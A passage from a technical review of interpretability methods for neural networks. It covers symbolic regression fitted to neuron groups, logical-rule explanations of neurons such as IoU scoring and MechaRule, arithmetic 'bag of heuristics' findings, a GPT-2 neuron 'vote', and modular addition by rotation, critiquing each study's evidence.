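|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 3 |

The two inputs with two matched words have ratios of 1.0 and 0.25, so a coalition's value should differ between them if it follows the ratio but not if it follows the count. The input with eight matches has the same ratio as the first input but a different count, so the reverse should hold between those two. These three inputs can't separate the ratio from the number of missing words, because neither differs between the first and third inputs and both differ on the second. The four-word query can separate them, because it has the same ratio as the second input but half as many missing words.

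A test of this kind can rule out only the alternatives that someone thought of, so there could always be a fourth candidate that fits all four rows. The documents should also have the same length and repeat their words equally often, or the coalition might be responding to one of those properties instead.

### Matching digit groups to shapes

The clearest examples of readable groups in *Hedonic Neurons* come from the digit network in the appendix. In the pictures, one group responds almost only to the digit 7, and another responds to 3, 5 and 6, which share a curved stroke in their lower half. Chowdhury and colleagues trained this network from scratch, so its groups don't show what fine-tuning added to a base model.

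Chowdhury and colleagues also compare the groups with six shapes: a bar at the top or bottom, a vertical stem on the left or right, a loop in the centre, and a diagonal stroke. For each shape, they average the strength of the matching edges in the relevant part of the image over the 128 images on which a group is most active. They then keep the shape with the highest average. In the third layer, the mean score is 0.42 for groups based on the ablation score and 0.29 for hierarchical clusters. Groups found by the same hedonic method average only 0.17 in a network with random weights and 0.19 in one trained on shuffled labels.

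These shape scores are close to what a symbolic description needs, because anyone can compute them from the image. But the test covers only the images that activate each group most strongly. Chowdhury and colleagues don't report how well a shape score predicts a group's value across all 10,000 test images, including those where the group is inactive.

The descriptions also leave some cases unexplained. A 5 usually has a bar at the top too, so if the group for 3 and 7 detected only top bars, it should respond to many 5s. The group must also depend on something else.

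It's also unclear how typical the pictured groups are. A group that responds equally to 0 and 8 would have a digit purity of about 0.5, but these coalitions average 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Groups that respond to a shape shared by several digits must either favour one digit heavily or be exceptions.

### How symbolic regression works

Symbolic regression builds formulas from a set of inputs, such as the number of matched words $m$ and the query length $q$, and a set of operations, such as addition and multiplication, so it doesn't need a complete list of formulas. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) uses PySR, an existing search program, to apply symbolic regression to parts of neural networks.

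PySR represents each formula as a tree in which every operation, input and constant is a node. The formula $2r - 0.5$ has five nodes: the subtraction, the multiplication, the input $r$ and the two constants. The number of nodes is the formula's complexity, unless the user assigns a higher cost to some operations. The search imitates evolution:

1. Create several separate populations of formulas.
2. Draw a few formulas from a population, usually two, and compare them by a score that combines accuracy and complexity. The better one usually wins.
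3. Copy the winner and change the copy at random. The program may replace, add or remove a node, or swap part of the tree with another good formula.
4. Accept or reject the new formula with a probability that depends on its score.
5. After a number of such contests, simplify the formulas and adjust their constants to fit the data.
6. From time to time, move formulas between populations.

For example, the program might start from $0.5m - 0.5$, replace the input $m$ with $m/q$, and then adjust the constants to get $2m/q - 0.5$, the ratio formula from earlier.

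Throughout the search, PySR records the most accurate formula it has found at each complexity. This record is the Pareto front. To suggest a single formula, PySR calculates how much each step along the front reduces the error per added node:

$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\ln(\text{loss}_j/\text{loss}_{j-1})}{\text{complexity}_j - \text{complexity}_{j-1}}.$$

For example, in *SymTorch*, Tan and colleagues wanted a formula for one output of a network that had learned how particles attract or repel each other. In the table, $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles, $r$ is the total distance and $m_2$ is the second particle's mass. The formulas omit an overall factor and an added constant, and the scores are calculated from the published errors.

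| Nodes | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $\Delta x / r^3$ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | $m_2\,\Delta x / r^3$ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | $m_2(\Delta x + \Delta y)/r^3$ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | $m_2(\Delta x + 0.59\,\Delta y)/r^3$ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | $(m_2 + 0.06)(\Delta x + 0.59\,\Delta y)/r^3$ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The program chooses the formula with 18 nodes. Adding two more nodes barely improves the fit, which is a good reason to stop there. But the formula with 16 nodes scores nearly as high despite having twice the error, so a small change in the data could have led the program to choose it instead. It is safer to look at the entire front than to rely on the program's choice.

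The choice of inputs affects the result as much as the search does, because it determines which ideas have simple formulas. If the ratio $r$ from the reranker example is among the inputs, $2r - 0.5$ has five nodes, as many as the count formula $0.5m - 0.5$. If the program must build the ratio from $m$ and $q$, the formula grows to seven nodes with division, or to eight with *SymTorch*'s default operations, which include reciprocals but not division. The search then favours the count formula whenever both fit equally well, as they would on queries of equal length.

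The number of possible formulas also grows very quickly with the number of inputs, so a search could not use all 4,096 entries of the residual stream. The inputs for a reranker would have to be a short list of named quantities, and the search could not find a formula that depends on anything else.

### Force laws from graph networks

Symbolic regression has been used to explain trained networks since 2020, when Cranmer and colleagues applied it to graph networks trained on simulated particles. These networks treat particles as points and interactions as connections between them. One MLP computes a message for each pair of particles. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and a second MLP turns the sum into the particle's acceleration. The researchers recovered known force laws by fitting formulas to each MLP separately. According to Tan and colleagues, the approach also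 led to a new formula for the density of dark matter that outperformed hand-designed ones.

Splitting the network makes the search much easier. If the right formula for each of the two MLPs is among 1,000 candidates, searching for both together would mean considering a million combinations, while searching separately would mean considering only 2,000 formulas. This is a strong argument for dividing a language model into smaller units before looking for formulas, provided the units have separate jobs.

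In the particle networks, they do because the forces on a particle add up, and so do the messages. A message with as many entries as the force must therefore be a linear transformation of the force. The constant 0.59 in the table comes from this transformation, which mixes the horizontal and vertical parts of the force in an arbitrary proportion, much as the scale of a gated neuron is arbitrary. The formula gives the correct force law, but training could have produced a different constant.

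Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with four force laws and several kinds of network. For each law they searched for formulas for two message entries, or eight searches per kind of network. An unrestricted network with 100 entries per message gave a correct form in four of the eight cases. Networks with messages of only two entries, either from the start or after gradual pruning, gave a correct form in all eight. These counts include formulas with a small extra constant or a missing direction.

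Yet the networks predicted the particles' motion about equally well. For a force proportional to $1/r$, the average error was 0.26 for the unrestricted network, 0.25 for the one with two entries from the start and 0.28 for the pruned one. A network can therefore be accurate while its individual outputs have no simple formula. Tan and colleagues explain that without restrictions, a network may split one function across many parts. The neurons of a fine-tuned language model have no comparable restriction, so we may learn little about them from the easier cases in physics.

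### Symbolic regression on transformers

One response is to build a transformer that is easier to describe. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a "Discrete Transformer" whose residual stream is a list of separate numbers rather than a vector of overlapping features. New results go at the end of the list instead of being added to existing numbers. Attention can only copy numbers from one position to another, and each small MLP typically reads just two of them. After the model is trained on simple algorithmic tasks, PySR finds expressions such as $2u_1 + u_2$ for these MLPs. Zhang and colleagues report that the restricted inputs let PySR find exact expressions, not just approximations.

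Their reasons for changing the architecture also explain why an ordinary transformer is hard to describe. Its features overlap, and no part of it is a clean function of a few inputs. Reducing a coalition to one value solves this problem for the output, but its inputs are still thousands of mixed numbers, which an analyst may not be able to replace with a few named quantities.

Tan and colleagues also replaced complete MLP layers with formulas in an ordinary transformer, the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used principal components to compress each layer's input to 32 numbers and its output to eight, then used PySR to find a formula for each of the eight outputs from 6,000 sample tokens. They measured the damage as the increase in perplexity from the original model's 10.79. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well. The table compares using the formulas with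 removing the layers, and with compressing the data but keeping the original MLPs.

| Layers replaced | Formulas | Compression only | Layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.44 | +0.45 | +0.57 |
| 4 | +2.55 | +2.96 | +3.82 |
| 7 | +6.38 | +10.06 | +9.26 |

The formulas do only about a fifth to a third less damage than removing the layers does. These are favourable cases, since Tan and colleagues started with the layers that were easiest to replace. For one of the earliest layers, compression alone raised the perplexity by about 5, while the formulas raised it by nearly 2,000.

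Even this modest gain may not come from the formulas themselves. The compression subtracts the average output before it finds the components, and the reconstruction presumably adds it back. Removing a layer also removes this average, so a formula that always gave zero might do better than removal. A linear map from the 32 inputs to the eight outputs might do better still. Without these two comparisons, it's impossible to know how much the more complicated expressions contribute.

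The meaning of the inputs matters a great deal for interpretation, but not for making the model faster, which was the aim of this experiment. We could replace a layer with a formula over "component 3" and "component 17" and still not know what the layer does.

Tan and colleagues also fitted formulas to the answers of a whole model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on four simple tasks. For addition, multiplication and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, the correct formula appeared on the Pareto front, but the program's selection rule picked longer formulas with terms such as sines and reciprocals. For counting the ones in a string of six digits, the correct formula did not appear. The researchers interpret the extra terms as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic, but the terms could also come from fitting a flexible formula to a few isolated wrong answers.

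In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) give a stronger warning. They trained a transformer to predict simulated planetary orbits, which it did accurately, and then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Applying symbolic regression to the predicted forces produced a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of the data. The follow-up study *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the problem persisted in a transformer the size of GPT-2 with up to 20 billion tokens of training data.

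Vafa and colleagues studied the model's output rather than a group of neurons, but their result suggests a check. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, even if the group doesn't follow one, so an analyst could divide the queries into several sets and run the search on each. If one set gives a ratio and another gives a logarithm of document length, the group probably has no single formula over the chosen inputs.

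### A BM25-like formula inside a reranker

None of these studies fits a formula to a group of MLP neurons in a fine-tuned language model. The closest is *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025), which studies attention heads in a 12-layer version of MiniLM, a small transformer fine-tuned as a reranker on MS MARCO.

Lu and colleagues found 13 heads in which query words attend strongly to the same word in the document and weakly to similar words. Adding up a query word's attention over the document gives a "matching score", a kind of word count that includes near-synonyms. In most of these heads, the first occurrence of a word raises its attention sharply and further occurrences add little, as in BM25. They also found a single direction in the model's word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input) whose values correlate with IDF at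 −0.71.

They then combined the two in a formula for the model's relevance score. If $u_i$ is the negative of query word $i$'s value along that direction, and $s_i$ is its matching score, the formula is

$$\text{score} \approx \beta_0 + \sum_i \bigl(\beta_{1i}\,u_i + \beta_{2i}\,s_i + \beta_{3i}\,u_i s_i\bigr).$$

The product $u_i s_i$ corresponds to BM25's product of rarity and word count. A separate linear regression for each query length determines the weights.

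On 12 search collections, the formula's median correlation with the model's score was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for ordinary BM25 and about zero for random inputs. Squaring these correlations gives 0.71 for the formula and 0.21 for BM25, so the formula explains slightly more variance than the best alignments in *Hedonic Neurons*. However, the comparison favors the formula because its weights could adapt to the score, while the alignment test uses quantities as they are.

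The formula's document rankings are less informative. Its average NDCG@10 was 0.45, compared with 0.51 for the model and 0.35 for a regression on random inputs. Ordinary BM25 scored 0.53, higher than the model, although its scores correlate much less with the model's. BM25 had also selected the candidate documents, so a good ranking on this test is poor evidence that two methods use the same formula.

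Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may follow other word-matching formulas, such as simpler products of word count and rarity. One could distinguish between these formulas by giving each the same number of free weights and comparing their fits on queries where their predictions differ. Lu and colleagues also did not examine the MLPs, which they mention as a possible source of the unexplained variance.

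Their formula also differs from a description of a neuron group in that it predicts the model's final score and takes values from inside the model as inputs. The matching score is easier to understand than a principal component because it has a clear role, but one still can't calculate it from the text alone.

The same approach would be feasible for a reranker's neuron groups. Chowdhury and colleagues have released their fine-tuned models and coalitions, so someone could record each coalition's projected output on queries of varied length and search for a formula over matched words, query length, document length and word rarity. Tan and colleagues took about ten minutes on a laptop processor to find the formulas for one particle network. At ten minutes per coalition, the roughly 4,000 coalitions of one model would take about four weeks on one such laptop.

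## Describing a unit by logical rules

A formula predicts how large a unit's value is, while a logical rule predicts only whether the unit is on. A rule is enough for a unit with two distinct states, and it can also use facts that have no natural size, such as whether the query is a question. Writing a rule requires defining what counts as "on". One threshold isn't enough for a gated neuron, which needs at least one rule for large positive values and another for large negative ones.

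### Scoring a rule by overlap

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, introduced the method that later work builds on. They count a unit as on whenever its activation exceeds a threshold. They also need a list of concepts, each of which is either true or false for every input. A rule joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and its score is the intersection over union (IoU):

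$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{inputs where the unit is on and the rule is true}}{\text{inputs where the unit is on or the rule is true}}.$$

The table takes an example from *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) and adapts it to a reranker. "High coverage" means that the document contains at least three quarters of the query's words, and "repeated word" means that at least one query word appears in the document more than once.

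| Input | Unit | High coverage | Repeated word | Short document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | On | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | On | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Off | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | Off | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Off | No | Yes | Yes |

High coverage is true for inputs 1, 2 and 4, and the unit is on for inputs 1, 2 and 3. Both hold for two of the four inputs where at least one holds, so the IoU is 0.5. The other two concepts each have an IoU of 0.4.

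Hundreds of concepts produce too many combinations to try, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. They keep the ten best rules, extend each by one concept, keep the ten best results, and repeat. This can miss the best rule. In the example, a search that kept only one rule at a time would start with "high coverage", extend it to "high coverage AND short document" (0.67), and find no further improvement. These searches normally allow each concept only once in a rule, and the best rule under that limit is "high coverage, OR a repeated word in a document that is not short", which scores 0.75. The search misses this rule because the second half scores only 0.33 by itself and is discarded. A beam of ten makes such misses rarer but doesn't prevent them.

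Mu and Andreas tested 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier against 1,105 concepts, counting a unit as on at the 0.5% of image locations where its activation was highest. The mean IoU was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for rules that combined up to ten. These scores are low. If a unit and its rule are on equally often, an IoU of 0.099 means that the rule holds at about 18% of the locations where the unit is on. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% also responded to something unrelated.

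They also studied a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. One of its units resembles the reranker example. The rule for this unit is true when the two sentences share more than 75% of their words, the second has no adjective, and the first doesn't contain "people". It is also true whenever the first sentence contains "basket" or "tv". The IoU is only 0.118, and "basket" and "tv" look like accidents of the data.

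A high IoU can be even less informative. Another unit in the same model scored 0.586 with a rule that the first sentence must contain a noun and the second must not contain any of three particular words. Most sentence pairs satisfy this rule, and Mu and Andreas label the unit "unclear". A rule that is always true has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the unit is on, so anyone reporting an IoU should also report that share.

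The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) objects that the method compares a unit only with the input, so it is unclear how much the unit affects the output.

### Wider ranges, new concepts and the best rule

Later work removed several limits of the original method, though all of it concerns image models. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides a neuron's activations into ranges and searches for a rule to describe each range, instead of describing only the highest activations. This would suit gated neurons, because large negative activations could have their own rule. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the fixed list of labelled concepts with a segmentation model, which marks the parts of an image that match any label the user enters.

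La Rosa and Gilpin's search finds the best rule, which beam search can miss. In the setting of the original study, trying every rule would take about 280 trillion operations. They avoid this by calculating, for every partial rule, the highest IoU that any extension could reach. If this limit is below the score of a rule already found, they can discard the partial rule and all its extensions without losing the best rule. The calculation is exact for locations with a single concept and gives upper and lower limits where several concepts overlap. Their search takes about as long as an exhaustive beam search. They found that when concepts overlap, 10 to 40% of the rules from beam search were not the best available.

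The concepts used to describe a reranker would normally overlap. For example, every document that contains at least 75% of the query's words also contains at least 50% of them. Because of this overlap, beam search would probably miss some of the best rules.

The guarantee covers only rules built by adding one new concept at a time. This excludes a rule such as "(short query AND full coverage) OR (long query AND high coverage)", which joins two separate pairs. The best rule under the guarantee can still describe the unit poorly, because all the rules it covers may do so.

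### MechaRule: from rules to causal units

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) presents MechaRule, which addresses the survey's objection by describing a unit's effect. Its rules predict on which inputs ablating the unit changes the model's behaviour.

Its "neurons" are single entries, or coordinates, of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream, not neurons in the sense used so far. Each entry combines all the inner neurons of a layer, so a rule for it doesn't identify which of those neurons are responsible.

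In the arithmetic experiments, the models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with numbers from 0 to 299. Sovrano and colleagues first look for rules that separate right answers from wrong ones. A language model compares batches of both and proposes properties such as "the first operand is divisible by 3" or "the result lies between 175 and 200". The researchers keep only properties that a program can check. They then fit decision trees that predict whether the model answers correctly, turn the branches into if-then clauses, and join the most useful ones with OR. Each clause divides the prompts into those that match it and those that don't. The later stages handle initially right and initially wrong answers separately, so within each group an ablation can change correctness in only one direction.

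To reduce the work, the second stage chooses a varied sample of prompts from each set and ranks the model's components by a gradient-based estimate of their influence. In Qwen2-1.5B, all 43,008 coordinates (1,536 in each of 28 layers) remained candidates after this step.

The third stage ablates groups of coordinates in one layer by replacing them with their average values while the model generates its answer. It measures the flip rate, the share of answers that change from right to wrong or the reverse. Since this rate comes from at most 64 prompts per set, the method calculates an upper confidence bound, a value the true rate is unlikely to exceed. If the bound is below 0.2, the method discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group in half and repeats the test on each half, down to single coordinates.

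If a group flips 6 of 64 answers, the bound is just below 0.2 and the group drops out. If it flips 7, the bound is just above 0.2 and the search continues. The same test decides which single coordinates count as causal, so a coordinate can qualify with an observed flip rate of only 11%. One published example qualifies at that rate, with a bound of 0.21.

This search needed 2.14% as many ablations as testing every coordinate. It found 129 of the 133 coordinates with flip rates of at least 0.5, but only 791 of 1,198 overall. It did much worse at finding coordinates whose ablation corrects a wrong answer. In Qwen2-7B, it found 120 of the 160 coordinates whose ablation turns right answers wrong, but only 11 of the 168 whose ablation turns wrong answers right.

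In the fourth stage, the rule learner searches for a rule that predicts which answers flip when one coordinate is ablated. Sovrano and colleagues score the rule by the Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables that is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for none. They require a coefficient of 0.70 for a high-quality rule. For example, if an ablation flips 100 of 1,000 answers, a rule that selects 100 answers, 73 of which flipped, has a coefficient of 0.70.

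| Model | Correct answers | Causal units | Rule reaches 0.70 on held-out prompts | Rule reaches 0.70 on all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 41 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 224 |

About half of the arithmetic units (241 of 485) therefore have a rule that works on prompts not used in the search. Across all six settings in the main study, 399 of 1,749 units (23%) have such a rule. So most of the units that matter have no good rule over the available properties.

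In Qwen2-7B, only 41 units pass the test in the last column, compared with 114 on held-out prompts. This is odd because the last column is the easier test, with the rule learner choosing and scoring its rules on the same prompts. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The held-out prompts may be unusually easy to predict, so the figure of 114 needs some caution. Another 115 held-out rules come from GPT-J, but that model solves only 2% of the prompts, so an ablation has few right answers to change.

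The controls suggest that the rules from the first stage help, but not decisively. With those rules, 399 units reached the required level. The number was 342 when Sovrano and colleagues instead split the prompts by similarity of the model's internal representations, and 124 when they used rules learned from shuffled labels.

The abstract reports that ablating the units eliminates 97.6 to 100% of the right answers and successful jailbreaks. These percentages come from ablating each unit alone and counting an answer if at least one of the ablations flips it, although the abstract could be read as describing one joint ablation. Similarly, 72.8% of Qwen2-7B's wrong answers became right under at least one ablation, but using this to improve the model would require knowing the right answer in order to choose which unit to ablate.

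A rule can also predict flips for a reason unrelated to the unit. If the model can barely multiply large numbers, many different ablations will disrupt those answers, and "multiplication with a large result" will predict the flips for all of them because it describes prompts whose answers are easily disrupted. One could check for this by testing each unit's rule on the flips caused by ablating other units. If the rule predicts those flips equally well, it doesn't describe its own unit.

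### One dominant unit or a cooperating group

Sovrano and colleagues found that one unit often accounts for most of a group's effect. In layer 4 of Qwen2-7B, they ablated a group of 475 coordinates and measured accuracy on two sets of arithmetic prompts that the model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 1% on one set and 0% on the other. Ablating just one of the 475 coordinates lowered it to 3% and 0%. They measure dominance by dividing the largest effect of a single unit, or of a small subgroup, by the effect of the whole group, which gives almost 1 here. However, this coordinate may not be specific to arithmetic, because large transformers often have a few coordinates with unusually high values, and replacing one of them can disrupt almost any task.

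Dominance and the synergy that Chowdhury and colleagues claim for groups of neurons could both be true, even though they seem to conflict, because each method is biased towards the kind of effect it is designed to find. MechaRule returns only single units. If ten units back one another up, ablating all ten changes the answer but ablating any one doesn't, so the search would narrow the group down to individual units and then reject them all. *Hedonic Neurons* selects partners by an interaction score and doesn't report how much a coalition's strongest member does alone.

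The papers also use different terms for the same interaction. If ablating either of two units flips an answer, Sovrano and colleagues call the effects overlapping, since ablating both adds nothing. The published version of *Hedonic Neurons* gives the same two units a positive pair score, which counts as synergy, because the answer needs both. The formula in the preprint has the opposite sign and would count them as redundant. MechaRule's data contain such a pair. In layer 26, ablating two coordinates separately flips 46% and 57% of one set of answers, while ablating their whole group of 860 flips only 61%. If ablating the group flips every answer that ablating either coordinate does, at least 42% of the answers need both coordinates.

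To decide between dominance and synergy in a given model, one would have to ablate a whole group and then each of its members, always in the same way. The outcome should be the model's final score, because a yes-or-no answer can flip only once and therefore hides differences in size. Suppose reverting a 28-neuron coalition lowers a reranker's score by 0.15. The separate effects would distinguish four cases:

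| Pattern | Drop from the strongest neuron alone | Sum of all 28 separate drops |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron dominates | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Neurons contribute separately | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Neurons depend on one another | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| Neurons back one another up | 0.00 | 0.01 |

This would take only 29 ablations per coalition. In the first case, a rule for the dominant neuron would be enough, so there is no reason to describe the group. The second case has no synergy either, but a group value could still be useful if the neurons follow the same quantity. Only the last two cases require a description of how the neurons combine.

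### Many small rules behind arithmetic

Even if a rule describes each unit well, there may be no good rule for the whole ability. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found this pattern in language models without special arithmetic training. They studied neurons in the MLP's inner layer, mainly in Llama3-8B. For each operation, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the 16 later layers could reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

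Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the model's scores for numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to even operands or to a particular remainder. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics" because the neurons' small contributions add up to an answer without any fixed order of steps.

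As a simplified example, suppose a model is computing 226 − 68. One neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 160, and a third to every number ending in 8. Only 158 gets three points, so the model gives the right answer even though none of the neurons subtracts.

The researchers classified each neuron by comparing the prompts on which it contributed most with the prompts that fit a heuristic. They accepted a match if the overlap exceeded 0.6, and 91% of the neurons matched at least one type of heuristic. This is a fairly generous test, since every neuron had several chances to match and the researchers had chosen the types after looking at activation patterns. They acknowledge that the types reflect what people find recognisable.

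The ablations provide better evidence. Zeroing all neurons of one heuristic type lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and by less on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues also used the heuristics to predict which neurons would be needed to answer a particular prompt. Ablating those neurons lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number from heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 of the predicted neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

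Their study of wrong answers shows a limit of rules. The prompts the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right, but slightly less total support for the correct number. A list of rules is therefore not enough to predict the model's mistakes without also knowing how strongly each neuron supports an answer.

Together, the rules and their strengths form a complete but impractical symbolic description. For subtraction, it would have about 3,200 entries. The formula $a - b$ is much shorter but doesn't explain the errors. Grouping neurons by heuristic type would shorten the list and give each group one rule. These groups might be easier to describe than groups based on co-activation, although this method uses the descriptions to choose the groups.

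A set of rules can also add up to a simple formula. Suppose four neurons in a reranker switch on when at least one, two, three or four words of a four-word query appear in the document, respectively, and each adds 0.25 to the score. Each neuron follows a threshold rule, but their contributions sum to exactly the covered-query-term ratio. An analyst who finds many small rules should therefore try to fit a formula to their sum.

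MechaRule, which studied the same task in 2026, supports part of this account. It also found that a small share of units had large effects, and about half of these had a rule. But 42 of the 50 strongest units in Qwen2-7B were in layers 3 and 4, whereas Nikankin and colleagues looked at the second half of the network. A gradient-based ranking of the same Qwen2 units again favoured late layers, with 37 of its top 50 in layer 27. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that such rankings find the units that contribute most directly to an answer, while ablation finds those the answer depends on.

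Qwen2 may also calculate differently from the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, which treat a number such as 226 as one token. The researchers warn that their conclusions may not hold for models that read digits separately, as Qwen2 does.

### A vote with an exception

A rule for a whole group would be more useful than a rule for each member. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) proposes one for eight neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 3,072 neurons in each MLP. Seven of the eight are on for most tokens. The other, neuron 2123, is usually off and tends to switch on when most of the seven are off. Balogh compares the seven to a committee and neuron 2123 to an exception handler, the part of a program that runs when the normal procedure fails.

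He used about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and counted a neuron as on if its activation was above 0.1. He also measured how much the model's perplexity rose without the layer's entire MLP.

| How many of the seven are on | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 on | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 31.6% |
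| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

The pattern is very regular. The simplest rule for it is that neuron 2123 is on if at most two of the seven are on. This rule describes the neuron fairly well, but far from exactly. By the counts behind this table, the neuron is on for 76% of the tokens the rule selects, and the rule catches 67% of the tokens where the neuron is on. Its IoU is 0.55 and its Matthews correlation is 0.68, just short of the level MechaRule requires.

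Balogh also emphasises that neuron 2123 and each of the seven are 93 to 98% mutually exclusive. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two unrelated neurons that are on for 78% and 11% of tokens would already be about 89% exclusive by his definition. Of 1,000 random sets of eight neurons with a similar mix of rates, 220 had a higher average exclusivity than the real set. The gradual change in the table is stronger evidence. The rate for neuron 2123 falls by 94 percentage points from the first row to the last, compared with 54 in the best random set. However, Balogh picked his eight neurons because their rates differed most between two kinds of token, while the random sets were not the result of a search. A fairer control would use neurons found by an equally thorough search.

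The vote also can't be a causal mechanism, because neurons in the same layer can't switch one another on or off. The eight must be responding to related properties of their shared input. Balogh's own test fits this explanation, since setting neuron 2123 to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1% and forcing it on made no measurable difference. He calls the neuron diagnostic, not causal. The last column of the table shows that the MLP matters more when few of the seven are on, but it doesn't show that the seven cause this.

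The approach adds little as a predictor of when the MLP is needed. A small decision tree over on-off neurons predicted this correctly for 80.7% of tokens, compared with 74.7% for always giving the more common answer. The baseline is high because a linear calculation is often enough. According to the companion paper *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026), a single matrix multiplication can replace 40% of individual MLP computations in GPT-2 Medium without measurable loss.

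A follow-up, Balogh's *Darkness Visible* (2026), writes the account out as a program with 27 named neurons: the seven committee neurons, neuron 2123 and 19 others that are active with it. Setting neuron 2123 and the 19 others to zero raised perplexity by 2.1%, whereas removing the whole MLP in the first paper raised it by 16.9%. Most of what the layer does therefore happens outside the named neurons, as Balogh acknowledges. He does not report ablating the seven committee neurons as a group.

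The two papers also report different basic measurements. For the same model and the same collection of text, neuron 2123 has an activation above 1.0 on 6.2% of tokens in the first paper and 11.3% in the second. More seriously, the first paper's counts show that neuron 2, one of the seven, is on for 78% of all tokens but only 32% of those where neuron 2123 is on. In a table in the second paper, five of the seven are on during exceptions at 0.96 to 1.01 times their usual rates, which would mean that they hardly respond. The second paper's definition of "on" also counts negative activations, which may explain part of the gap. But if the vote disappears under a slightly different definition, the rule is much less robust than it appears from the first table.

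It is also unclear where else such a structure exists. The first paper reports versions of it in several layers, while the second concludes that only the last layer has it. The second paper's conclusion rests on an automatic search that failed to find the known group in the last layer. The highest score the search found there for how often two neurons are on together was 0.123, although the known group reaches 0.998. The search could therefore easily have missed similar groups in other layers.

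In GPT-2 Medium and Large, Balogh looked only at neurons with the same index numbers as in the small model. These neurons are unrelated to the ones in the small model, so the lack of a clear pattern is not evidence against the vote. Nobody has yet tested the vote properly in a second model.

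## Deriving a formula from weights or replacing representations with symbols

The formulas and rules so far were fitted to a unit's recorded values on many inputs. In a few small networks, researchers have instead worked out from the weights what groups of neurons compute. The clearest case is addition modulo a prime $p$, which works like adding hours on a clock. With $p = 7$, for example, 5 + 4 = 9 wraps around to 2.

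### Addition as rotation

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues showed that a small transformer trained from scratch on this task places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), early work also found that each neuron uses a single frequency. The frequency $k$ is the number of times the representation goes around the circle as the input runs from 0 to $p$. With $w = 2\pi k/p$, the number $a$ becomes the pair $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and school trigonometry gives

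$$\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb) = \cos(w(a+b)),$$
$$\sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb) = \sin(w(a+b)).$$

The remainder takes care of itself, because adding $p$ amounts to a whole number of turns. To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc) = \cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

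For 5 + 4 with $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, the two cosines multiply to 0.20 and the two sines to 0.42. The difference is −0.22, which is the cosine of $2w$, as it should be. The scores for all seven candidates are:

| Candidate | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

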